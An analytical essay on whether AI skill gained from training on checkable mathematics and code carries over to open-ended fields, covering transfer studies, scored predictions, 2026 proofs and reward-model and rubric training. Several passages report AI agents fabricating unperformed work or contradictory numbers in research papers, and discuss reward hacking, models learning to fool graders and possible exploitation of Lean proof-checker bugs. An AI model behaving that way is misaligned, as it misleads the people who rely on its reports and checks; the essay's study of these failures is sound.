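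The analogy is persuasive about the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size, since a student with 10,000 hours of practice would probably still make a decent programmer. Sutskever's argument from evolution is better. Evolution may have prepared people over millions of years to see and walk well, but mathematics and programming are too recent for that. If people still learn them quickly and reliably, they probably have a better way of learning. Sutskever takes this as proof that such a method is possible, and he said he had opinions about what it was but couldn't discuss them. He also runs SSI, a company that had raised $3 billion to pursue its own approach, so he would benefit if the usual one fell short.

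Others doubt that the goal is possible at all. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) discusses the 1955 proposal that gave the field its name, which conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. She calls the idea that learning and intelligence are computable an "unfounded assumption". Her objection shows only that the founders hadn't proved their conjecture. Sutskever's point that people can learn this way is some evidence for the conjecture, but only if a computer can reproduce whatever the brain is doing.

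A narrower claim is that language models can never reach human-level reasoning in every domain. A reader answering Ruthenis pointed out that a model writing out its working can, roughly speaking, carry out any computation. Reinforcement learning then becomes a search through possible programs, starting from ones that resemble human reasoning. I would not put much weight on this, since training may never find the right program at an affordable cost, even if one exists. But it does move the dispute from what is possible in principle back to how much transfer developers can get for their money.

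### A growing gap without a missing method

One can accept much of this evidence without concluding that anything fundamental is missing. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. They also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, although they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. These views are compatible because AI can improve at both kinds of task while improving faster at one.

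Part of their evidence is a test in which an AI system did open-ended research. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese repost of a Nature article, describes the test. Kapoor's team took the research questions from two papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. One asked for a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other for a fault detector for a type of neural network. A system built around Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of computing per question to do the research and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

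The system ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, wrote a credible literature review and caught its own fabrications, but its papers scored only 2 and 1 out of 6. It committed to a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when a method failed, and reviewed its own work so leniently that it kept shrinking its conclusions until they meant little. It also left much of its time and computing power unused. Some experts blamed the harness and thought tighter constraints would fix part of the problem.

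Two papers are weak evidence of a large gap, and the graders may have been hard to please because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. A single round of tests also cannot show that the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with better models, and the later rounds should be much more informative than the first.

### What would refute each premise

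If a developer removed training on checkable tasks from a leading model and its reasoning barely suffered, that would refute the claim that recent gains come mainly from such training. Experiments on open models such as DeepSeek's R1 make that result unlikely, but outsiders can't run the experiment on the leading companies' models. The secrecy Marcus complains about at OpenAI is therefore a problem for sceptics too, because outsiders who don't know how the model learned to prove theorems can't know that Lean and synthetic data were responsible. Sutskever told Patel that companies now use more computing for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, but he was relying on what people said on Twitter.

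To refute the claim that most other questions lack an easy check, someone would have to build a grader that agreed with good lawyers about, say, the quality of legal advice, and that a model couldn't learn to fool during training. This may be possible, because judging work is often easier than doing it. Toner, for example, says she is a terrible designer but can tell a professional logo from an amateur one. Whether models judge well enough has to be tested in each subject, and developers are trying them as graders in nearly all of them.

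Testing how much reasoning transfers to other subjects requires a different experiment. After pretraining, a developer would train a model only on mathematics and code, then have specialists in other subjects grade its work without knowing which model wrote it. The premise that too little transfers would be false if the model improved to the level of a competent practitioner, or close enough that a few examples made up the difference. Without such a threshold, someone could call the transfer "too little" whatever the result. Researchers have begun to run smaller experiments of this kind.

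Some products are hard to use as evidence because outsiders can't tell which premise they count against. OpenAI trained Deep Research, its web research tool, by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Toner couldn't tell whether OpenAI had found a way to check such work automatically, or whether earlier training in mathematics and code had helped the underlying model learn it quickly. The first would count against the premise that work in other subjects is hard to check automatically, and the second against the premise that training in mathematics and code transfers poorly to other subjects.

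A long training run in which experts' blind ratings kept rising along with the score would settle the question about substitute scores. An early rise wouldn't be enough, since Ruthenis also expects some benefit. Even exact checks carry a related danger. Sutskever suspects that companies design training tasks with the public benchmarks in mind, so scores improve faster than usefulness. Patel replied that the human researchers were then the real reward hackers, meaning those who exploit a score without doing what it should measure.

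### The line is not between science and everything else

Much of biology and medicine is slow and expensive to check, whereas a program can check some work in law and business. People therefore misstate the argument when they suggest that AI would master the sciences and struggle with the humanities, law and business. Kapoor and colleagues note that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. In law, a program can look up whether a case cited in a brief exists and work out whether a claim missed a filing deadline. In business, it can compare a sales forecast with actual sales a few months later.

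*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that science has its own open-ended work. In its test, scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up their own research, along with conditions that a good follow-up paper must meet. Nine AI agents each wrote 15 papers, in fields including plasma physics and computational chemistry. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agents claimed work they had never done or reported numbers that contradicted their own records.

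That is a very bad result for AI science, but only moderate evidence that the failures come from lacking an easy way to check the work. A program could catch many of the most common failures by comparing a paper's numbers with the logs, and a developer could train a model to avoid them. The conditions that depend on a scientist's judgement are a better test of the argument, and no paper fully passed those either.

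Mathematics also has questions that no proof checker can settle. Mathematicians can use Lean to verify a proof, but not to decide which conjecture is worth proving or which new concept would open up a field. Ruthenis made this point in March 2025, doubting that faster checking of conjectures would bring paradigm shifts even in "hard" subjects. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, a later essay apparently also by Ruthenis, contrasts inventing information theory with deciding whether two formal expressions are equivalent. A model might become superhuman at problems like checking equivalence but remain poor at ones like inventing a theory.

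So premise 2 should refer to tasks rather than subjects. Almost every profession has some tasks that a program can check quickly, some that it can check slowly, and others that depend on judgement. The proportions differ between professions, and clients tend to pay the most senior people for the tasks that need judgement. The published evidence is also skewed towards tasks that are easy to check. Another reader of *A Bear Case* observed that models soon master benchmarks that are easy to mark, and that researchers rarely use ones that are hard to mark. A researcher at the evaluation organisation METR replied that this was a big limitation of METR's own work.

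### Ruthenis's predictions, scored

*A Bear Case* is unusually useful because it committed its author to predictions. This is how they looked in December 2026:

| Prediction, March 2025 | Due | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 improves on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 did on GPT-4, and nothing up to GPT-6 is paradigm-shifting | 2029 | Wrong about the products |
| Models probably beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but it may take years | End of 2025 | Too hedged to score |
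| Rival views of AI progress lose nearly all their plausibility | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Longer reasoning does not lead to mathematics being "solved" | None given | Looks wrong |
| Reports of AI innovating on its own prove misleading | None given | Wrong on the mathematics, holding up in AI research |
| Language models remain useful tools, with no AGI and no broad agents | 2030s | Open, but under strain |

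The first verdict needs a qualification, because Ruthenis meant models built by multiplying the scale of pretraining and suspected even then that OpenAI would use the name GPT-5 for something else. Pretraining alone may have brought as little as Ruthenis predicted. But Astra, which OpenAI called GPT-6, learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median person needed, which is more than "subtle quality-of-life improvements".

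Mathematics was the biggest miss. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced he had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. The original hypothesis, about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers, had been open since 1859. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), proofs separating major algebraic complexity classes also appeared in the same ten days, as did solutions to a series of conjectures in combinatorics, some of them from a 16-year-old running her own AI pipeline on a laptop.

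The Riemann proof was a joint effort. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, says that Alpöge guided the models extensively over several months and argues that current AI could not have done it alone. VentureBeat likewise says that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. This is a fair objection to calling the proof autonomous, but the result still counts heavily against Ruthenis's forecast. In early 2025, Ruthenis didn't expect longer reasoning to get nearly this far, with or without a mathematician in charge.

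Ruthenis had also written that if mathematics were solved, the rest of the predictions might no longer hold. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* narrows that exception, arguing that language models could automate formal mathematics without being AGI because they can recall an obscure theorem where a person would have to invent something. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, accuses sceptics of a "shell game", dismissing each new result once it arrives and demanding the next. That charge doesn't really fit here, because *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* made its argument when models were still mostly assisting with proofs and searching the literature. But since the theory allows for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, its support has to come from models failing to produce new ideas, not from the remaining gaps in formal mathematics.

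Ruthenis's argument has held up better on that narrower question. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could independently find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. These are early results from a single comparison. Ideas could be scored exactly, but scoring them was expensive, so the models may have failed either because they lacked good ideas or because they had too few chances to test them.

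A much larger experiment had a similar outcome. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes twelve weeks in which 936 agents, run by 35 human laboratories, wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. The agents reliably found mistakes when they ran the code, but had few new ideas. Most of the experiments used small models, which made the results easy to check but may have limited what there was to discover.

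The prediction about agents is the hardest to score. Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning to produce reliable tools for fixed tasks, which would "fall flat on their faces" anywhere else. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's agents could finish, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Agents that complete nearly half of such varied work are more than tools for fixed tasks. But all of these tasks come from AI development, the field OpenAI's researchers know best, and OpenAI still describes people as central to its research.

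## Does skill in mathematics and code carry over to other subjects?

Researchers measure transfer by training a model on one subject and testing it on others. Academics ran many such experiments in 2025 and 2026, mostly on small open models. Nearly all the experiments found some transfer, but their results differ on how much there is and which models benefit.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

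A model trained on mathematics and a model trained on chat usually differ in both the prompts they practised on and the method used to score their answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately. The study took Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters that had not yet been taught to act as an assistant, and trained a fresh copy for each combination of prompts and scoring method. Every copy was trained with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm and went through 5,000 prompts fifteen times, which took about three hours on eight graphics processors.

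The prompts came from competition mathematics, web questions in many subjects (mostly scientific), or ordinary chatbot requests. The first two kinds had reference answers, so a verifier could mark the responses. The alternative was a reward model, which scored the whole response without a reference answer.

Yin and colleagues then tested every copy on mathematics, code and open-ended conversation. In the two conversation tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another language model picks the better of two replies, one from the trained model and one from a fixed baseline model, so the scores are win rates. All figures below are percentages.

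| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 (mathematics) | AIME (harder mathematics) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
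| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training a raw model on competition problems with a verifier raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 4.3% to 29.9%, though the problems included no conversations. When Yin and colleagues instead trained a copy to imitate 5,000 chat conversations, its win rate fell to 2.6%. Imitating chats should also teach a model to answer the question and stop, so learning that habit probably doesn't explain the gain.

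The transfer then levelled off. Training on chat prompts with a reward model raised the same base model to 61.2%, so training on mathematics with a verifier produced 45% of that improvement on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% of it on Arena-Hard. More training on problems with checkable answers doesn't seem to help. General-Reasoner-4B, which another team trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, reached only 30.3%. This comparison is less controlled than the others because that team used its own algorithm and settings.

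The effect of the reward is clearest on the web questions. Replacing the verifier with the reward model on identical prompts raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 35.1% to 47.8% and barely changed the mathematics scores. Unlike the reward model, the verifier does not reward clear explanations.

The transfer from chat to mathematics is more surprising. The copy trained on chat, without a verifier, scored 79.2% on MATH500, against 79.8% for the copy trained on mathematics. Its reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0% of the problems, so it learned more than how to format its answers. In mathematics, the copy trained with a verifier kept a clear lead only on AIME, the hardest set.

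Sceptics who think that checkable tasks teach too little can point to the gap between 29.9% and 61.2%, which extra checkable questions apparently didn't close. But their first premise, that gains in reasoning come mainly from checkable tasks, looks weaker if a model can improve its mathematics by practising conversation. However, the base model could already solve most of MATH500, and 1,000 chat prompts were enough to raise its score to 76.4%, so almost any sensible training may bring out this much of its existing ability. Yin and colleagues also suspect that a strong reward model has learned something about what a correct answer looks like, in which case it was working as a rough verifier. Neither effect would be enough to take a model from competition problems to new theorems.

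The models were also small. Yin and colleagues repeated four of the runs with 8-billion-parameter models and found the same pattern (35.6% against 63.6%), but those are still tiny by 2026 standards. The judge was also a language model. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower win rates, 8.9% and 21.9%, but in the same order. A bigger problem is that AlpacaEval 2 measures which reply a judge prefers. A reward model is trained to predict preferences, so the chat run was trained on almost exactly what the test measures. A confident, well-organised reply about a contract dispute could win the comparison even if it got the law wrong.

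Developers can combine the two rewards. Training on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat with the reward model produced 83.2% on MATH500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard, better than either stage alone, though only 48.8% on AlpacaEval 2. The plateau applies to training with a verifier alone, and developers can get past it by adding training with the reward model.

### Law and history with an answer key

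In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to widen the range of questions a verifier can mark. They collected about 230,000 questions in finance, the social sciences, the humanities and science from educational websites and forums, and kept only those with short answers. Simple matching rules marked answers to these questions badly. For example, they reject "4.9 N·m" if the key has "4.9 J", although the two are the same amount of work. Of the answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judged correct, the rules accepted 22.2%, while a small language model trained as a verifier accepted 78.7%.

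Ma and colleagues also reported scores by subject on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that tests law and history more directly than chat preferences do. The comparison included SimpleRL, a model that a different team had trained on mathematics alone. SimpleRL and the version of General-Reasoner shown here started from the same 14-billion-parameter base model.

| Subject | Base model | Trained on mathematics only | Trained on many subjects |
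|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 63.0 | 75.8 | 78.8 |
| Business | 61.1 | 69.5 | 71.9 |
| Philosophy | 46.1 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| History | 44.4 | 53.8 | 59.1 |
| Law | 31.9 | 37.2 | 39.7 |

In law and history, training on mathematics alone produced about two-thirds as much improvement as training on many subjects. This fraction is rough because the two teams trained their models differently, but Ma and colleagues found something similar when they used only the mathematical part of their own data. Training on that part raised the score on the whole exam by 11.5 points, compared with 13.3 for the full data. On SuperGPQA, a harder, graduate-level exam, the gains were 4.9 and 8.8 points.

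These figures are the best available evidence that mathematics teaches a model to reason in general, but they are still not very strong. Some of the rise probably comes from a raw model learning to work through the options before it picks one. Law stayed at the bottom, and its gains depended on the exam. The 4-billion-parameter General-Reasoner improved by 3.2 points in law on MMLU-Pro but by only 0.1 on SuperGPQA. Exam questions with an answer key are also checkable tasks, whatever their subject. Someone who can pick the right option may still be unable to say which facts in a client's story matter, and none of these exams tests that.

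### Why the experiments disagree

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than twenty open reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other subjects. Training method was the best predictor of whether gains transferred. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually transferred their gains, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost other skills.

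Huan and colleagues trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter base model on the same mathematics problems, one by reinforcement and the other by imitation. On tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, reinforcement raised the average score from 45.7% to 53.2%, while imitation lowered it to 21.1%. On reasoning tests in science, code, planning and medicine, reinforcement raised the average from 30.2% to about 51%.

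However, two-thirds of that last rise comes from a single planning test. The base model scored 10.7% on it, and every trained version scored between 65% and 69%, including those that had learned by imitation. Because the trained versions scored so similarly, the jump seems more likely to come from the base model's failure to give answers in the expected form than from reasoning learned from mathematics. Without the planning test, the average rose from about 37% to 46%. The medical exam score rose by only 2.6 points.

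Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained on mathematics problems from the same collection, but reinforcement learning moved the performance of Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. Choosing reinforcement over imitation therefore doesn't guarantee transfer. However, Gemma was already a finished assistant, while Qwen was a raw base model, which can improve easily on almost any test. Some of the transfer that researchers report may consist of those easy gains.

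Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain the split by strategies. Training on mathematics makes a model favour the approaches that paid off there, and these may or may not suit the next problem. Call the favoured approaches S and the ones that work on the new problem M. In their simplified theory, the chance that the trained model picks a working approach is

P(S and M) / P(S)

where both probabilities come from the model before training. Suppose it used approach A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and only B and C work. It then picked a working approach half the time. If training favours B and C, that rises to 100%. If training favours A and B, it falls to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, and if training favours only A, it falls to zero.

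Real models did narrow their approaches in this way. Over 240 questions, the average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But about 13% of the trained model's responses used an approach that the base model hadn't tried in sixteen attempts at the same question. Those approaches may be new, or the base model may just use them rarely.

Another explanation is that transfer depends on pretraining. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models on 3,000 problems from each of six domains. The models generally improved at mathematics, code and science even when trained on other domains, but they needed specific training to improve at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do and reading tables. The first three domains are common in pretraining text and the others are not,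 so the researchers think training on any subject can bring out what a model partly learned in pretraining.

The experiments found much the same pattern in models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, with no noticeably better transfer in the larger one. The hardest tasks gained least from training in other domains. Keeping only the more difficult mathematics problems raised the smaller model's AIME score by 5.9 points but lowered its score on a basic coding test by 9.2. A company that trains on ever harder mathematics might face the same trade-off, although it could mix in other tasks to prevent it. In the same experiments, training on a uniform mixture of all six domains worked about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone.

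Some evidence on mathematics contradicts this account. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports guaranteed minimum accuracies, rather than measured ones, for models trained on mathematics, code, database queries or general reasoning. Mathematics was the best subject to train on, raising the minimum in each of the others, by as much as 25.9 points in general reasoning. It was also the hardest subject to improve by training on others, and training on database queries lowered its minimum by 4 points.

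Researchers can't yet predict which training will help. Suvarna, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *SUPERNOVA*, trained a very small model on one language task at a time and then gave it a broad reasoning test. Its score ranged from 13.9% to 21.5% depending on the task, and some tasks left it scoring lower than it did without training. A task's difficulty and the similarity of its wording to the test's were both poor predictors of the result. From the tasks that had worked, they built a set of 25,000 checkable questions, many of them about causes or the order of events. Training on this set raised the share of BIG-Bench Hard problems the model solved within eight attempts from 52.4% to 81.5%, while its performance in mathematics hardly changed.

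The two explanations lead to different predictions about law and history. If transfer depends on familiarity, skill in mathematics should help with both subjects much as it does with science, because pretraining text is full of both. If a set of strategies carries over, skill in mathematics should help with working out how a statute divides an estate but might hurt with weighing two witnesses who contradict each other. None of these studies had lawyers or historians grade the answers, so they don't show which explanation is right.

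### What AI proved in October and November 2026

The leading companies have not published comparable experiments on their own models, which are far larger. Outsiders can see only what those models achieve, and in the autumn of 2026 the models achieved a great deal in mathematics.

On 26 October OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps. Computer scientists knew faster methods, but the hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers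 posted simpler proofs within days.

Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The term 2^o(n) means that the exponent in the running time grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

The next result needed slightly more human help. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect every point in a network with the lowest total weight. It uses no randomness and runs in time proportional to the size of the network, a combination that computer scientists had sought for decades. In an account that Aaronson relayed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", using OpenAI's GPT-6.2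 Astra, and that they themselves verified, simplified and clarified.

People contributed most to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In August, after a research version of Claude had made progress on a related problem, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. By October, Aaronson notes, AI had proved a weaker form of it, which confines the relevant zeros to within 3/8 of the line where the hypothesis puts them. Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, announced the full proof the following month.

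Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge set himself and Claude to combining two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and guided the work to the matching setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me". An older proof of a related theorem depends on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function vanishes at a point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity, so the new proof imitates it with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude proposed the chain's length, √X links for a sum of length X, and Alpöge expects that detail alone to astonish mathematicians.

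### What Lean and mathlib do

Alpöge released the 17.4 million lines of Lean, in about 175,000 files, without a conventional paper. Nobody could check that much code by reading it, but nobody has to, because Lean, a programming language for mathematics, checks proofs automatically. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof as code, and a core program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier results.

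Mathlib is the mathematics library for the proof assistant Lean. Over several years, hundreds, perhaps thousands, of people have added more than two million lines of mathematics to it, so a new proof can use any standard theorem in it instead of starting from the axioms.

Lean can't check whether a theorem's formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by it. For the Riemann hypothesis, the organisations behind Lean and mathlib certified both the statement and the proof a day after the announcement, according to VentureBeat, and the statement matched mathlib's own version. But when Anthropic released a proof on 23 November separating two algebraic complexity classes, it acknowledged in its paper that only AI readers had judged whether the formal statements matched the informal ones.

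Lean has also had bugs, some of which once allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Aaronson thinks a determined AI could probably exploit such flaws, but he sees no sign that one has. By his count, nobody has had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several results without one have been retracted.

### Is this Deep Blue again?

Marcus calls the Riemann proof amazing but doubts that it means much for AI outside mathematics. He points out that Alpöge steered the work and that Claude relied heavily on Lean and mathlib, which presumably do little for open-ended problems in biology or business. The proof reminds him of IBM's computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by brute force, a method that didn't generalise to much else.

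Marcus is right about the steering in this case, but his objection doesn't apply to the 3-SAT algorithm, which Claude found unaided, and barely applies to the spanning-tree algorithm. He had also heard of no new techniques or concepts in the Riemann proof. But Alpöge describes new Fourier-analytic ideas and a use of theta lifts that surprised even him, although other mathematicians will need time to judge how much of this is useful elsewhere.

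The point about tools is better. Lean can only check proofs, so it didn't supply the idea of a chain √X links long, and Khanna and colleagues verified the spanning-tree algorithm themselves. But Lean may have mattered more during training, when it could have checked millions of attempts. Marcus complained in October about OpenAI's secrecy. The company hadn't said whether its model wrote each proof in one go or went back and forth with Lean. Knowing this would help to separate the model's skill from Lean's contribution.

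Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue is his weakest argument. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas these results came from Claude and GPT-6.2 Astra, which are general-purpose language models. OpenAI offers Astra to the public for all sorts of work. A general model can still have a narrow skill, though, and the fairer version of Marcus's worry is that training made these models very good at mathematics without making them much better at law. The experiments on small models show that something like this can happen.

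Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis "doesn't help you negotiate a contract better". The theorem itself certainly doesn't, but the model that helped to prove it might negotiate better than its predecessor. Anthropic could test this by giving both models the same negotiations.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, draws a more alarming conclusion. As Mowshowitz quotes him, he expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". He accepts Marcus's distinction between what can and can't be tested, but Marcus has in mind medicine and business, where good tests are scarce, while Yudkowsky has in mind AI research, where a developer can measure whether a new training method works. If he is right about AI research, a model could help to build a better successor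 without being good at history, and the successor might learn history in some other way.

One forecast is weak evidence that skill in mathematics may not carry over to forecasting. When asked for the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window, Claude said 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. It did not consider that someone might be asking because a proof already existed. Human forecasters made a similar mistake, as they were still predicting 2035 a week before the proof was announced.

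Physics gives a closer comparison, because one model, GPT-6 Astra, worked on two projects. In November it led the detailed proofs, with Lean checks, for the physicist Nathaniel Craig's strategy for defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid. Ten days later Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted an 83-page quantum theory of gravity that he had developed with Astra. No program can check whether that theory describes the universe, and physicists are still arguing about it, so nobody can yet tell whether Astra reasoned as well about gravity as it did in the proofs.

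## Can models be trained on questions that have no checkable answer?

No program could mark Chandrasekaran's theory of gravity, most legal advice, or an account of why a war began, so developers who want to train a model on such work need another source for the score. Researchers have tried human preferences, written marking criteria, arguments between models, the probability of a reference answer, and events that settle a question later. Each has brought some improvement. The sceptics' fourth premise is that the improvement stops under heavy training, so the most useful evidence comes from late in a training run.

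### Reward models and over-optimisation

To build a reward model, a developer shows people pairs of answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. A network then learns to give every answer a score r such that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. The network can then score any number of new answers, and reinforcement learning proceeds as it does with a verifier, using the score r instead of a 1 or 0. The developer needs a large set of comparisons but no reference answers.

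This is how Yin and colleagues trained the chat model that reached 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2. Reward models with only 3 and 4 billion parameters brought the win rate to about 54%, and they did slightly better on Arena-Hard than the 8-billion-parameter one. Longer answers and better formatting don't fully explain the gain. When the Arena-Hard scoring discounted length and formatting, the model trained on chat still won 77.0% of comparisons, against 62.8% for the one trained on mathematics with a verifier.

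Those were short runs, though, and a reward model only approximates what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a developer optimises a language model heavily against that approximation. Paying people to judge answers throughout would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised a language model's answers to score highly on the smaller models. The scores from the smaller models kept climbing, while the score from the large one rose, levelled off and then fell.

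The simplest version involves no training. A model writes n answers and a small reward model picks its favourite. Quality, as judged by the large reward model, followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, so it measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the small model's errors reduce that gain. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, where R = α²/4β. If, for illustration, α is 1 and β is 0.25, picking the best of 148 answers reaches the peak, with R = 1. Picking the best of 8,100 lowers R to 0.83, because the top-scoring answer among so many is more likely to be one that the small model overrates. Under reinforcement learning the curve was R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

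Bigger reward models and more comparisons both improved results, so even in 2022 there was reason to expect better graders to help. Halving β in the first formula doubles both the height of the peak and its distance.

Collecting more comparisons turns out to be a slow way to improve a grader. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the gain in quality can't exceed

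σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread in quality among possible answers, and p the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is large, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Results from experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely matched the predicted shape. The theorem assumes that nobody uses earlier results to choose which answers to compare, so it doesn't cover a developer who keeps collecting comparisons on the improved model's answers.

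### Rubrics

A reward model gives no reasons for its score. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, replaced it with a rubric, a written list of criteria for each question. For about 20,000 medical prompts, a strong model read a reference answer and wrote between 7 and 20 criteria, labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. A 7-billion-parameter model then wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a model grader compared them with the criteria, and GRPO did the rest. In the most transparent version, the score is

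(total weight of the criteria the answer meets) / (total weight of all the criteria)

with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. RLVR is the special case with one criterion that a program can check.

The best variant, in which the grader read the criteria and chose a single mark out of ten, beat training on marks given without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors. In a separate comparison on 1,000 of those conversations, a model trained with doctors' rubrics scored 34.8%, and one trained with model-written rubrics did about as well at 35.9%. The score fell to 32.0% when the model writing the rubrics didn't see a reference answer. So the method still depends on expert work, but more on good answers than on expert-written criteria.

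GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and the main test, so part of the headline improvement may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly rather than from giving better answers.

### Marking a legal memo

Suppose a bakery orders an oven for delivery by 1 March. On 28 February the supplier asks for more time, and the owner emails back "No rush." By 20 March the oven has not arrived, and the bakery wants to cancel and recover its deposit. The contract requires written notice of cancellation. A competent lawyer would see that the email matters most, because by sending it the bakery may have given up its right to insist on 1 March.

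Memo A says so, concludes that the bakery probably can't cancel yet, and advises setting a firm new date, but omits the notice clause. Memo B says that the bakery can cancel because the oven is late, quotes the notice clause, advises sending a letter, and adds that "issues such as waiver may arise". The case and memos are invented, but the weights come from Gunjal and colleagues.

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B, lenient grader | Memo B, strict grader | Memo B with one more sentence, strict grader |
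|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers clearly whether the bakery can cancel, with a reason | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| States that the email may have waived the deadline | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mentions the notice clause | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends a next step | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids citing cases that don't exist | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 3.9 in total | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

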